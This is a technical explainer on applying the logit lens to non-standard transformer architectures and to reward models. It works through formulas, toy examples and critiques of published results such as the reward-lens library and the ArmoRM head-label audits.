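Here W is a square matrix, b is a constant vector, and b_v holds one constant per token. GELU is a nonlinear function that keeps large positive numbers and pushes negative ones towards zero. The correct readout replaces h_L with h_ℓ and keeps everything else. Because W is square, a program that skips this network still runs without an error, but it gives the unembedding a vector in the wrong coordinates. The readout should also be taken at the masked position, because BERT predicts the missing word there rather than at the position before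 it.

The GELU makes exact attribution impossible. If one layer contributes 1 to an input of the GELU and another contributes −1, the total is 0 and so is the output. Applying the GELU to each contribution separately gives 0.84 and −0.16, which add up to 0.68. An alternative is to remove a layer's contribution from h_L and rerun the head, which takes little compute because the head is so small. This measures the layer's actual effect on the head's output, but the effects of the different layers need not add up to the full logit.

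OPT-350M, a small model from Meta, has a simpler extra step. Its stream has 1,024 dimensions but its unembedding rows have only 512, so a matrix P converts one to the other:

z = W_U P h_L

Since P is linear, one can compute W_U P once and use it as the unembedding everywhere. Scores then split exactly into parts at the head, although OPT-350M is also a post-norm model, which separately complicates attribution. Leaving out P causes a size mismatch that stops the program, so the mistake can't produce wrong results. P also maps at least 512 of the stream's dimensions to zero, so nothing a layer writes there can appear in the readout.

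### Heads that predict several future tokens

Some developers train a model to predict the token after the next one as well. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a large open model with an extra module for this purpose. Write t_i for the token at position i and h_i for the trunk's final state there. The main output head predicts t_{i+1} from h_i. The module first combines h_i with the embedding of that next token:

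h′_i = M [ RMSNorm(h_i) ; RMSNorm(Emb(t_{i+1})) ]

The semicolon joins the two vectors end to end, and the matrix M brings the result back to the normal size. A transformer block then processes h′_i, and the main model's output head converts the result into a prediction of t_{i+2}.

The module needs the embedding because the trunk computes h_i without access to t_{i+1}. Suppose a text continues with either "hot soup" or "cold beer", each with probability one half. The best forecast of the second word from h_i alone gives "soup" and "beer" a probability of one half each. If the module also receives the word "cold", it can predict "beer".

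The report contrasts this design with that of Gloeckle and colleagues (2024), which predicts the additional tokens in parallel with independent output heads. A parallel head for the second word has no information about which first word the model chose, so it would give "soup" and "beer" equal probability. Taking one word from each head could then produce "cold soup".

To apply the lens to a parallel head, one feeds it h_ℓ instead of h_L, which gives a provisional prediction for that head's position. The equations for DeepSeek-V3's module also require t_{i+1}. In an existing text this is the actual next token, but one can also try several candidates and see what the model would predict after each. The module's transformer block also attends to earlier positions, so those should receive layer-ℓ states too, just as DecoderLens replaces the encoder states at all positions.

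The next token's embedding can make such a readout look better than it is. After "Los", the word "Angeles" is a good guess whatever the trunk state contains. A fair baseline would run the module with the same next token but trunk states from unrelated text.

None of this affects the ordinary lens for the next token. DeepSeek-V3's main model works without the module, which users can discard after training. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report suggests that training with the module may lead the model to plan its representations for later tokens. If so, the trunk may hold information about t_{i+2} that a next-token readout does not show.

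### Looped models and their closing layers

A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times, which adds computation without adding parameters. Some looped models run a few closing layers, often called a coda, before the norm and the unembedding. Huginn-3.5B, an open research model, has two opening layers, four looped layers and two closing layers. With 16 passes through the loop, a token goes through 68 layers.

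One can read a state s from inside the loop with the plain logit lens or with the coda lens, which runs the closing layers first:

CodaLens(s) = W_U norm( Coda( norm(s) ) )

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, compared them on 100 short arithmetic questions such as "(9 + 8) * 2". Which one worked depended on the layer. They counted how many of the top five tokens could begin a number. The table shows this pattern and one set of top tokens for the loop's first and last layers.

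| State | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| After the loop's first layer | Many numbers: "5", "3", "1", "answer", "None" | Almost no numbers: "answer", "answers", "tru", "clarification", "spa" |
| After the loop's fourth layer | Almost no numbers: "inc", "unity", "friendships", "igne", "impulse" | Nearly all numbers: "6", "5", "1", "7", "2" |

Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth layer differs because its output goes back to the start of the loop and, after the final pass, to the closing layers. The closing layers never receive the output of the first three layers in normal operation, so there is little reason to expect them to decode it.

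The coda lens is the correct choice at the end of a pass because it returns exactly what Huginn would output if the loop stopped there. Within a pass, neither the coda lens nor the plain lens has this guarantee. The plain lens produces digits after the first layer, but these could reflect the expected format as much as any calculation, because the prompt contains four worked examples with numerical answers.

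Lu and colleagues tested whether Huginn computes an intermediate result before the final one, such as 6 before 7 in "2*3+1". They used the layer that suited each lens and kept 67 questions that the model answered correctly. Both results rose quickly towards the top of the ranking, and the final one was generally ahead from the start, apart from a reversal around the sixth pass. They found no clear sign of step-by-step calculation. Plotting all the layers with a single lens would have shown large swings on every pass, which readers could easily mistake for steps in the model's reasoning.

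Readouts at the end of each pass behave much more regularly. *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) decodes the states at these points in four model families, using the closing layers where the model has them. In Huginn, the divergence from the final prediction fell from 3.0 nats after the first pass to 0.04 after the sixteenth. In Ouro-1.4B, which loops its entire stack and has no closing layers, it fell from 0.71 bits after the first pass to 0.013 after the third. Averaged over seven multiple-choice benchmarks, accuracy after one pass was 4.0 to 23.7 percentage points below the final accuracy, depending on the model.

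Training helps explain this regularity. Ouro's developers trained it to predict the next token after every pass, and Huginn's developers varied the number of passes during training. Both models therefore learned to produce intermediate states that can be decoded, whereas an ordinary transformer's middle layers get no such training. The fourth family, Looped-Qwen3, adds a loop to an existing model without retraining it, so such training may not be necessary.

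Liu and colleagues also used the early readouts to adjust the model's predictions. They subtracted the first pass's logits from the final logits and added a multiple of the difference to the final logits, which pushes the prediction further in the direction it had already moved. This raised the accuracy of Ouro-2.6B-Thinking on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 61.88% to 73.33%. The early readout evidently contains useful information about how the model revises its prediction.

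A variant of the method combines the hidden states before the closing layers instead of the logits after them, and its results show why those layers matter. In Huginn, using an early state lowered the average benchmark score by 0.58 points, while using the state after the sixth pass raised it by 0.83. Liu and colleagues explain that Huginn starts its loop from random noise, which the closing layers filter out. A plain logit lens on the first few passes would presumably decode some of that noise.

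The location of the norm can cause problems even in models without closing layers. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) study small looped models that follow a chain of relations from one entity to the next. One design applies the final norm inside the loop, so every state between passes is already normalized, and the other applies it only when reading the answer. In the first design, a logit lens that applies the final norm as usual would apply its learned gains twice, which could change the token ranking.

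With the right norm, the lens worked very well on these models. In the first design, it recovered the correct intermediate entity with 100% accuracy at the position where the model gives its answer, even on chains longer than any in training, but its accuracy was close to zero at the positions of the relations.

In the second design, information can remain decodable after the model can no longer use it. After further passes, the state for one entity still decoded correctly 96.9% of the time. But when Liang and colleagues transplanted it to a later position, the score for the correct next step was only 0.038, compared with 0.650 for a fresh copy of the state. Adding a single direction estimated from the difference between fresh and old states restored the score to 0.698. The lens gave the right entity in both cases, so it did not show that the model could no longer use the old state.

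### Several residual streams

In the models so far, one vector per position still reaches the output. Hyper-connections replace it with n parallel streams. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two large open models of this kind, which update their streams as follows:

X_{ℓ+1} = B_ℓ X_ℓ + C_ℓ F_ℓ(A_ℓ X_ℓ)

X_ℓ is a matrix with one row per stream. A_ℓ weights the streams to form a single input for the layer, C_ℓ distributes the layer's output among the streams, and B_ℓ mixes the streams. The model computes A_ℓ, B_ℓ and C_ℓ separately for each token.

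The state at layer ℓ is now a set of vectors, so the logit lens reading depends on how one combines them. If two streams are (2, 0) and (0, 1), their sum is (2, 1), which ranks A first among the toy model's three tokens. Weighting them by 1/4 and 3/4 instead gives (0.5, 0.75), which ranks B first.

Zero ablation points to the correct rule. If every later layer outputs zero, the streams still go through the remaining mixing matrices and then through whatever step the model uses to merge them. Writing w for the merging weights, this gives

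LogitLens(X_ℓ) = W_U norm( w B_{L−1} … B_{ℓ+1} B_ℓ X_ℓ )

The formula becomes much simpler under one condition. DeepSeek-V4 constrains each B_ℓ to have no negative entries and to have rows and columns that sum to 1. Such a matrix moves content between streams but leaves their total unchanged. In a model that merges its streams by adding or averaging them, all the mixing matrices therefore drop out, and the lens is the ordinary one applied to the sum of the streams. (DeepSeek-V4 enforces the constraint by 20 rounds of rescaling that end with the rows, so the column sums, which matter here, are only approximately 1.)

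By the same argument, direct attribution needs to weight each layer's output by the sum of the entries of C_ℓ, because the output enters the total once for each stream. In DeepSeek-V4, each entry lies between 0 and 2. A program that only adds up the layer outputs would omit these weights.

If the model merges its streams with unequal weights, the analyst can't drop any of the mixing matrices and must also decide whether to recompute them after the ablation or reuse those from the original run. The next layer receives A_ℓ X_ℓ, so that is the vector to use when studying the next layer instead of the output.

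Decoding a single stream is risky. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained a 781-million-parameter model with four streams, numbered 0 to 3. They set two streams to zero at one layer, restored one of them, and measured how much of the change in the output this undid, keeping the original mixing matrices throughout. When they did this with streams 0 and 2, restoring either one undid a similar share of the change (81% for stream 0 and 75% for stream 2). With streams 1 and 3, restoring stream 3 undid 82%, but restoring stream 1 undid only 67%, although the two streams were fairly similar.

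Similar streams are thus not always interchangeable, and removing one can leave most of the output intact. The model is small, and of 21,919 factual prompts, only 65 passed the test for whether it knew the answer. Peng and colleagues note that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not transfer directly. No logit-lens study of a hyper-connection model seems to have been published, so the formulas above remain untested on real ones.

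### Attention over earlier layers

Attention residuals, a design from the developers of the Kimi models, go further and remove the running sum. As *Depth Memory* (2026) and *Dual Attention Residuals* (2026) describe it, the model stores the embedding v_0 and the output of every sublayer, v_1, v_2 and so on, as separate vectors. Each sublayer has a learned query q and receives a weighted average of the stored vectors:

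a = Σ α_i v_i, with α_i proportional to exp( q · RMSNorm(v_i) )

The weights α_i sum to 1. This is ordinary attention applied to depth instead of text positions. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on an 80-billion-parameter model, describes a version that uses fewer resources by first adding up the outputs within blocks of eight sublayers, or four full layers. Later sublayers attend to the totals of the completed blocks and the partial sum of the current one.

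The lens's first assumption, that one vector per position carries everything forward, no longer holds because a later sublayer can skip the most recent output and retrieve one from a much earlier sublayer. Two of the three obvious candidates for the state at layer ℓ have problems. The input to the next sublayer depends on that sublayer's query rather than the output's query. The plain sum of all outputs so far resembles the old residual stream, but no component of the full version takes it as input.

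The third candidate uses the output's own weights. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) numbers the points at which the model mixes its stored vectors, and the numbering includes one after the last sublayer, so the output apparently has its own query, q_out. The closest equivalent of the logit lens applies that query to the vectors available so far and decodes the resulting mix m_ℓ in the usual way:

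m_ℓ = Σ_{i ≤ ℓ} β_i v_i, with β_i proportional to exp( q_out · RMSNorm(v_i) )

This agrees with zero ablation, even though a stored vector of zeros still takes a share of the weight, because its score is 0 and the exponential of 0 is 1. The zero vector reduces the weights of all the other vectors by the same factor, and the final norm removes that factor.

Even at the last layer, the plain sum can give a different prediction from the model's. Suppose the toy model stores (1, 0) and (0, 2), and the output weights them by 0.8 and 0.2. The weighted sum is (0.8, 0.4), so the model predicts A, but the plain sum is (1, 2), which gives B.

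Direct attribution still splits the final scores exactly if one fixes the weights and multiplies each sublayer's contribution by its α_i. But the weights depend on the stored vectors, so changing one sublayer's output also changes the weights on all the others. An ablation may therefore give a different result from the attribution.

AliceAI's RMSNorm has a learned scale that affects the weights, so any calculation of them has to include it. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) proposes several independent sets of weights over the same stored vectors, so one number per sublayer is not enough to describe the weighting.

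Published descriptions of the original design disagree. *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) says that the original design attends over running sums of outputs, not over separate outputs. It reports that in a 28-layer model of that kind, the largest weight fell to about 0.2 in the deep layers, compared with about 0.6 for separate outputs. The two versions need different formulas because an average of running sums counts early outputs more heavily than late ones. Checking the model's code is the only way to tell which formula applies.

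### What lens software does by default

Lens software often covers just the standard case. *LogitLens4LLMs* (Wang, 2025) applies the final norm and the output matrix to Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1, which is the right formula for both. The toolkit also records the outputs of the attention and feed-forward sublayers. The norm brings every vector to a similar size, so if these outputs are decoded through it, the prediction from a sublayer that barely affects the model's output can look as confident as the prediction from one that determines it.

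Wang's toolkit works with Hugging Face's transformers library, whose design makes some mistakes easy. In the library's version of Gemma 2, the soft cap is a separate step after the output matrix, so code that calls only the norm and the matrix skips it. For BERT, the library's standard function for fetching the output layer returns the last matrix without the small network before it. For GPT-2 and Llama, the last entry in the list of hidden states has already been through the final norm, so a loop that normalises every entry normalises the last one twice.

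Comparing the last layer's readout with the model's real output catches many of these errors, but not all of them.

| Model | Result of using only the norm and unembedding | Does the last-layer comparison reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Logit multiplier or soft cap | Right ranking, wrong probabilities | Only when one compares probabilities as well as top tokens |
| BERT's output network | Wrong scores without an error message | Yes |
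| Loop followed by closing layers | Unreliable readings at the end of each pass | No, if "last layer" means the last closing layer |
| Unequally weighted streams, read as a plain sum | Wrong mixture of streams | Yes, if the weights differ enough |
| Attention residuals, read as a plain sum | Wrong weights for earlier outputs | Yes, unless the output's weights are nearly equal |

The comparison is most misleading for looped models. Their last closing layer feeds the norm and the unembedding, so the comparison succeeds even when every reading from inside the loop is wrong. A better test is to run the closing layers on the state at the end of the final pass and check that the result matches the model's output.

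Models without a single residual stream also complicate how tools display results. *MicroLens* (2026), a viewer that offers the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, shows the residual stream as a grid of cells that users can read and edit. With hyper-connections, each cell would have to hold several vectors. With attention residuals, editing a cell would have no clear meaning unless the user first chose which stored output to change.

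## Reward models: reading hidden states along the reward direction

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, an estimate of how much people would like the answer. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Most reward models start as language models and keep the same layers and residual stream. Only the output head changes, from a matrix with one row per token to a single row. In principle, this makes them the simplest case for adapting the logit lens.

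### From language model to reward model

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, describe the usual recipe. Developers remove the language model's output head and attach a linear head that returns one score. With the final norm included, the reward for prompt x and answer y is

r(x, y) = w_r · norm(h_L) + c

Here h_L is the final state at the last token. In a model that reads from left to right, this is the only position whose state can depend on the whole answer.

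The training data consists of prompts with two answers each, one that a person preferred (y⁺) and one that the person rejected (y⁻). Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) converts the difference in reward into the probability that a person prefers y⁺. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, even if that amount differs between prompts. A single reward therefore has no absolute meaning, and the loss does not ensure that rewards are comparable across prompts.

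One could still multiply the hidden states by the original model's W_U, but at the last token this would predict what follows the answer, such as a marker for the next speaker's turn, whether the answer is good or bad. Reward training also does nothing to keep that prediction accurate. Even a correct ranking of tokens would not give the dot product with w_r, which alone determines the model's output.

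### The reward lens

In April 2026 Mohammed Suhail Nadaf published *reward-lens*, the library that projects hidden states onto the reward direction. Its central formula replaces W_U with w_r:

RewardLens(h_ℓ) = w_r · h_ℓ + c

Since only differences matter, the library applies the formula to the preferred and the rejected answer and subtracts:

Δ_ℓ = w_r · ( h_ℓ⁺ − h_ℓ⁻ )

The constant c cancels when one answer's reading is subtracted from the other's. Many chat models end every answer with the same marker, so in a model such as Llama, which adds no position vector to the embeddings, the two embeddings at the last position are identical. The difference therefore starts at exactly zero, and all the information that distinguishes the answers reaches this position through attention.

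The residual stream is a sum, so the projection splits into one term per sublayer. Write a_ℓ for the output of the attention sublayer in layer ℓ and m_ℓ for that of the feed-forward sublayer:

w_r · h_L = w_r · h_0 + Σ_ℓ ( w_r · a_ℓ + w_r · m_ℓ )

This is direct attribution with a single target. A 32-layer model has 65 terms, including the embedding. Each term has a value for the preferred answer and a value for the rejected one, and its pair difference is the first minus the second.

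Nadaf summarises the layer-by-layer curve by its crystallisation depth. This is the first layer at which Δ_ℓ has the same sign as its final value and at least half its size, divided by the number of layers. For example, if the differences after each layer of a four-layer model are 1, 3, 2 and 6, the crystallisation depth is 2/4 = 0.5, because the difference first reaches half of 6 at layer 2. The drop below half at layer 3 doesn't change the result.

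### The missing norm

These formulas leave out the final norm, which Nadaf treats as absorbed into w_r. We can multiply the norm's learned gains into w_r because they are fixed numbers, but w_r cannot absorb the division by the state's size because the divisor differs for each answer.

Suppose w_r = (1, −1). A preferred answer with final state (4, 2) has a raw projection of 2, and a rejected answer with final state (2, 1) has a raw projection of 1, a difference of 1. RMSNorm divides the first state by 3.16 and the second by 1.58, so both become (1.26, 0.63). The model gives both answers a reward of 0.63, so the true reward difference is 0.

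The sign of the raw difference can also be wrong. If the preferred answer's state is (4, 2.5), its raw projection is 0.5 higher than the other answer's, but after the norm its reward is lower, at 0.45 against 0.63.

An exact calculation for RMSNorm divides each answer by its own scale before subtracting:

r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) = (u_r · h_L⁺) / s⁺ − (u_r · h_L⁻) / s⁻

Here u_r is w_r with the gains multiplied in, and s⁺ and s⁻ are the root mean squares of the two final states. The terms for individual sublayers need the same divisors.

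The paper says that applying the norm at every layer barely affects the crystallisation depths, but it gives no figures. It also proposes a test: the contributions plus the constant should equal the model's own reward to within rounding error. The published formulas would fail this test because the raw contributions add up to w_r · h_L, without the norm. The test can pass only if the code handles the norm in a way that the formulas omit.

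### When the difference appears

Nadaf applied the lens to two open reward models with 32 layers each. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 has an ordinary head that produces one score. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 has a head that produces 19 scores and mixes them. For this model, the lens uses the average of the 19 directions. The test data were answer pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, with 200 pairs each for helpfulness, safety and correctness and 95 for verbosity. The table gives the means that *reward-lens* reports, with standard deviations across pairs for the depths.

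| Pairs | Skywork: depth | Skywork: final difference | ArmoRM: depth | ArmoRM: final difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 ± 0.13 | 6.4 | 0.73 ± 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Safety | 0.90 ± 0.11 | 9.4 | 0.78 ± 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Correctness | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 4.5 | 0.64 ± 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 5.2 | 0.68 ± 0.24 | 0.05 |

On Skywork, the difference typically reached half its final size about three layers before the end. Nadaf takes this as consistent with a single preference mechanism that the model assembles near its output. But training fitted w_r only to final states, and earlier layers may represent the same preference along other directions. A regression fitted separately at each layer could distinguish a preference that forms late from one that forms earlier and is only later aligned with w_r. Random directions would be another useful control, because if the residual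 stream grows with depth, differences along almost any direction will reach half their final size late.

Nadaf attributes ArmoRM's earlier and more variable depths to the way the head mixes its scores. This explanation is hard to accept, because the lens reads one fixed average direction and does not use the mixing weights. The mixing also could not have shaped the hidden states during training. According to *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), the paper that introduced ArmoRM, its developers trained both the 19 directions and the mixing network on saved features of a model whose layers they left unchanged.

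A more mundane explanation is that ArmoRM's final differences are small compared with the fluctuations across layers. The two models' units are not comparable, so 0.08 is not necessarily small in itself. But a fluctuating curve will soon cross half of a small final value by chance. In ArmoRM, the average depth increases with the final difference across all four kinds of pairs, from 0.64 at a difference of 0.02 to 0.78 at 0.10. Chance crossings would produce this order, though there are only four points. Skywork's depths show no such pattern. Recording the layer after which the difference stays above half its final value would test this explanation.

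The two models' curves correlate at 0.81 to 0.85 on one representative pair per dimension. This is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because any two curves that start near zero and rise towards the end would correlate strongly.

### Attribution against patching

Attribution also ranked the last feed-forward sublayer, number 31 counting from 0, among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs for each of the three larger categories in both models. On Skywork, sublayers 28 to 30 were nearly always in the top ten too. ArmoRM's other top contributors varied more, and for safety the second most frequent was the feed-forward sublayer of layer 12. Skywork's top contributors were also more similar across categories than ArmoRM's. The prominence of late sublayers in Skywork partly repeats the depth result, because when a difference doubles in the last few layers, the sublayers there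 must contribute much of it.

To test whether attribution predicts causal importance, Nadaf used the first pair for each of helpfulness, correctness and safety. For each of the 64 attention and feed-forward sublayers, he replaced its output on the preferred answer with its output on the rejected one and measured the change in reward (the patching effect). He then computed the rank correlation between the absolute attributions and the absolute patching effects.

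| Model | Helpfulness | Correctness | Safety | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | −0.445 (p = 0.0002) | −0.255 (p = 0.042) | −0.067 (p = 0.598) | −0.256 |
| ArmoRM | −0.282 (p = 0.024) | +0.125 (p = 0.325) | +0.075 (p = 0.556) | −0.027 |

The paper's caption to these numbers lists three negative correlations, two of them significant, but the numbers include four, three of them significant at the 5% level. The library's *reward-lens* project page describes the correlations as "negative to zero, never positive", which is true of the two means but not of ArmoRM's results for correctness and safety.

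Each correlation comes from a single pair of answers. The p-values treat 64 sublayers of one network as independent observations and don't measure how the result would vary across pairs. After a standard correction for six tests, only Skywork's helpfulness result remains significant. Nadaf acknowledges that the test covers single examples but considers the general conclusion robust.

### The last feed-forward sublayer

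For the Skywork helpfulness pair, where the correlation was negative, attributions were largest in late sublayers and patching effects were largest in early ones. The largest attributions were 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91, for feed-forward sublayers 31, 30 and 29. The largest patching effects were 30.31 and 11.53, for feed-forward sublayers 0 and 1, followed by 6.09 for the first attention sublayer. Patching the late feed-forward sublayers had almost no effect. Nadaf explains this by redundancy, in which parallel paths compensate when a late sublayer is changed.

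Redundancy cannot explain the result for sublayer 31, because no later layer exists to compensate. Only the norm and the head follow it. If one replaces its output at the final token with its output at the final token of the rejected answer, the raw projection falls by exactly

w_r · m_31⁺ − w_r · m_31⁻

This is the sublayer's pair difference in attribution, so patching and attribution have to agree. The norm could reduce the change in the actual reward, as it did in the example above, but the paper defines the patching effect on the raw projection.

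The mismatch may have arisen because the attribution ranking used contributions to a single answer instead of pair differences. The library computes both, and the paper does not specify which it compared with the patching effects. Suppose the last feed-forward sublayer adds 5.6 to the preferred answer's reward and 5.5 to the rejected one's. It would rank first by its contribution to a single answer, but its pair difference and patching effect would both be 0.1. Large shared contributions are likely if both answers end in the same marker.

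The patching procedure is another possible explanation. The two answers usually differ in length, and the library copies activations only at positions that exist in both texts. If the rejected answer is shorter, the final token of the preferred answer keeps its original activations. No attention sublayer follows feed-forward sublayer 31, so changing its output at earlier positions does not affect the reward. A change at layer 29 or 30 can reach the final token only through the few remaining attention sublayers. Patching effects would therefore shrink towards the top of the network, where attributions are largest, and this alone could produce a negative correlation. If the rejected answer is longer, the final token is patched, but with an activation from the middle of the rejected answer.

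A single pair is enough to check the code. If one patches only the final token, using the final token of the other answer, the effect for sublayer 31 should equal its pair difference.

The large early effect of 30.31 is almost five times the average final difference for helpfulness pairs, yet replacing every activation with those of the rejected answer would change the reward by only the difference between the two answers' rewards. Much of this effect probably comes from damage to the computation, because copying by position gives each token the early features of an unrelated token. The library has an option to flag patched activations unlike those in normal runs, but the reported correlations come from the standard patcher.

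Attribution and patching probably don't agree closely for all sublayers. An early sublayer can affect the reward almost entirely through later sublayers, and its own output may have almost no component along w_r. Attribution then misses the sublayer's importance, as it does in language models, so Nadaf's advice not to use attribution in place of patching is sound. The size of the disagreement in reward models is still unknown.

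### Concept directions

The library also computes directions for concepts such as agreement or formality. It takes pairs of texts, one that expresses the concept and one that doesn't, averages the difference between their hidden states, and scales the result to length 1. It then adds multiples of this vector to the residual stream and records the reward. On Skywork, the reward rose almost exactly linearly with the amount added. The agreement vector had a cosine similarity of 0.34 with w_r, and each added unit raised the reward by 1.002.

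The straight lines that Nadaf takes as a strong sign that the model represents agreement as a linear direction could instead result from where the vector is added. By default the library adds it at the final layer, where only the norm and the linear head come after it. Apart from the norm, adding α units of a vector v must change the reward by α (w_r · v), whatever v represents. The reported numbers fit this explanation. For all six concepts on Skywork, the slope divided by the cosine similarity is between 2.8 and 3.0, as expected if the slope is the cosine times the length of w_r. A test at a middle layer would be more informative, because the later layers could then respond to the change.

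Confidence and hedging, two of the six concepts, both have positive cosines with Skywork's reward direction (0.261 and 0.245), although one would expect them to point in roughly opposite directions. The example texts may share some other property, such as general quality, that the method picks up along with the named concept.

### ArmoRM's nineteen objectives

ArmoRM has no single reward direction. Its developers collected ratings for 19 objectives, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, from eight datasets, and fitted a linear regression from the final hidden state to each rating. A separate gating network with three hidden layers reads the state at the end of the prompt and returns 19 weights that sum to 1. A fixed matrix adjusts for bias in the combination. As a formula,

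r(x, y) = Σ_k α_k(x) ( w_k · norm(h_L) + c_k )

where w_k is the direction for objective k and α_k(x) is its weight for this prompt after the adjustment.

For most of its analyses, *reward-lens* uses the plain average of the 19 directions, which can rank answers differently from the model. Suppose there are only two objectives, helpfulness and verbosity, and answer A scores 0.8 and 0.2 while answer B scores 0.4 and 0.7. The averages are 0.50 for A and 0.55 for B, so the average direction ranks B higher. If the gate weights helpfulness at 0.9 and verbosity at 0.1 for this prompt, the model ranks A higher, with rewards of 0.74 for A and 0.43 for B.

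Nadaf considered it misleading to fold the gate into one direction, because the weights change from prompt to prompt. For any given prompt, however, they are fixed, and the model does have an exact reward direction:

w(x) = Σ_k α_k(x) w_k

Both answers in a preference pair follow the same prompt, and in a left-to-right model the answer cannot change the states at the prompt's tokens. The gate therefore gives both answers the same weights, so one can project both onto w(x). This needs only the gate's output, which the model computes anyway. The ArmoRM results above would have to be recomputed this way to describe how the model forms its actual reward.

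### Whether the labels fit

Nineteen named scores are easier to read than a single reward if each score measures what its name suggests. An informal audit, not peer-reviewed, tested whether they do by checking how often each head scored the human-preferred answer higher. It counted a head as valid if its accuracy was at least 65%, its effect size was positive and its result was statistically significant.

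On 800 pairs from hh-rlhf, a dataset of human choices between chatbot answers, only the readability head passed, with 71.1% accuracy. The safety head scored 52.0%, and the helpfulness head scored 42.9%, which is worse than guessing. On RewardBench, 17 of 19 heads passed, and the safety head scored 85.1%.

The two datasets measure different things. An annotator may prefer an answer for many reasons at once, so a head can measure verbosity and still fail to predict which answer the annotator chooses. The auditor therefore built pairs from HelpSteer2, a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA in which people rated each answer on five scales. In each pair, the answers differed by at least two points on one scale and by at most one point on the others.

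| Head | Accuracy on hh-rlhf | Accuracy on pairs that differ mainly on this scale |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 39.0% | 95.0% |
| Complexity | 38.0% | 85.7% |
| Coherence | 46.9% | 67.1% |
| Helpfulness | 42.9% | 67.0% |
| Correctness | 44.5% | 64.5% |

The evidence for the verbosity label is good. The complexity result is encouraging but comes from only 35 pairs. The evidence for the helpfulness label is much weaker, because four other heads predicted the helpfulness-based pairs better than the helpfulness head did. The engagement head reached 72%, and the safety, harmlessness and instruction-following heads each reached 71%. Some of these gaps are small for 200 pairs, but the helpfulness head clearly doesn't track helpfulness better than these four heads do.

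Across 1,600 answers, the helpfulness and correctness scores had a rank correlation of 0.94. The heads' weight vectors were close to orthogonal on average, and their similarity accounted for only 28% of the variation in how strongly the scores correlated. Orthogonal directions can produce correlated scores if the hidden states vary along both together. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) give identical scores on every state whose two coordinates are equal. Comparing the directions of two heads is therefore a poor test of whether their scores are independent.

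The auditor also trained classifiers to predict from the final hidden state whether a head's score was above its median, and they were 74% to 92% accurate. This result adds little, since each score is already a linear function of that state. Anyone who repeats the audit should first check the 19 head names and their order against the list published with the model, because a mislabelled row would look just like a head that fails.

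Zhang and colleagues build the readable parts into the model instead. They first train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a very large set. They attach it to the middle layer of a language model, discard all later layers, and train a linear head on the features:

r(x, y) = Σ_i w_i z_i

Here z_i is the strength of feature i. In the version based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, at most 192 of 65,536 features are active on any text, so the reward is an exact sum of at most 192 parts. There is no normalization layer between the features and the reward. One feature that responds to calculations and programming has a weight of +0.0008.

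The split is exact, but GPT-4o wrote the feature names after reading texts that activate each feature, so the names need the same kind of testing as ArmoRM's labels. Changing a weight w_i cannot change the reward of any text on which feature i is inactive, so one can edit the head and observe which rewards change.

### Reward models that keep the vocabulary head

Some reward models keep their unembedding. The simplest kind is a language model prompted with the question of whether an answer is good, and the reward is the probability it assigns to the token "Yes". The ordinary logit lens works unchanged on these models. At each layer, one can read the probability of "Yes" or project the hidden state onto the difference between the unembedding rows for "Yes" and "No".

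Implicit reward models are less direct. They compare the probability that a trained model π gives to an answer with the probability from a reference model π_ref, usually the model from which training started:

r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

The constant β sets the scale. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the reward is a sum over all tokens of the answer, and there is no single reward direction or position to read. A lens could replace each token's log-probability in both models with the logit lens's value at layer ℓ, then add up the differences between the models. At the last layer this returns the true reward. At early layers it would combine the logit lens's errors from both models, and no one seems to have published a test of it.

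Explicit and implicit reward models can use the same starting model, the same data and the same loss. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, asked why the implicit kind often ranks new answers less accurately. Their analysis freezes the hidden states and trains only the head. For an explicit model, one training step on a preference pair changes the reward of some other answer in proportion to

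h · ( h⁺ − h⁻ )

where h, h⁺ and h⁻ are the final states of the new, preferred and rejected answers. The reward rises if the new answer's state is more like the preferred one's, even if the two share no words.

The implicit model behaves differently, as one can see with answers of one token. For tokens a and b after the same prompt, the softmax's denominator cancels:

log π(a | x) − log π(b | x) = z_a − z_b

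Here z_a and z_b are the tokens' logits. Training on this pair changes only the unembedding rows of a and b. Two tokens that never appear in the training pairs keep their original rows, so their rewards stay equal however long training lasts. Razin and colleagues prove that the implicit model's accuracy on such tokens stays at chance, exactly 50%.

They trained all the parameters in their experiments and found the same tendency. In one experiment, the preferred answers agreed with a statement and the rejected answers disagreed, using four fixed phrasings for agreement and four for disagreement. Both kinds of model learned these phrasings perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still 100% accurate, but the implicit models were only about 2% accurate. Training had made the implicit models assign a higher reward to paraphrased disagreement than to paraphrased agreement.

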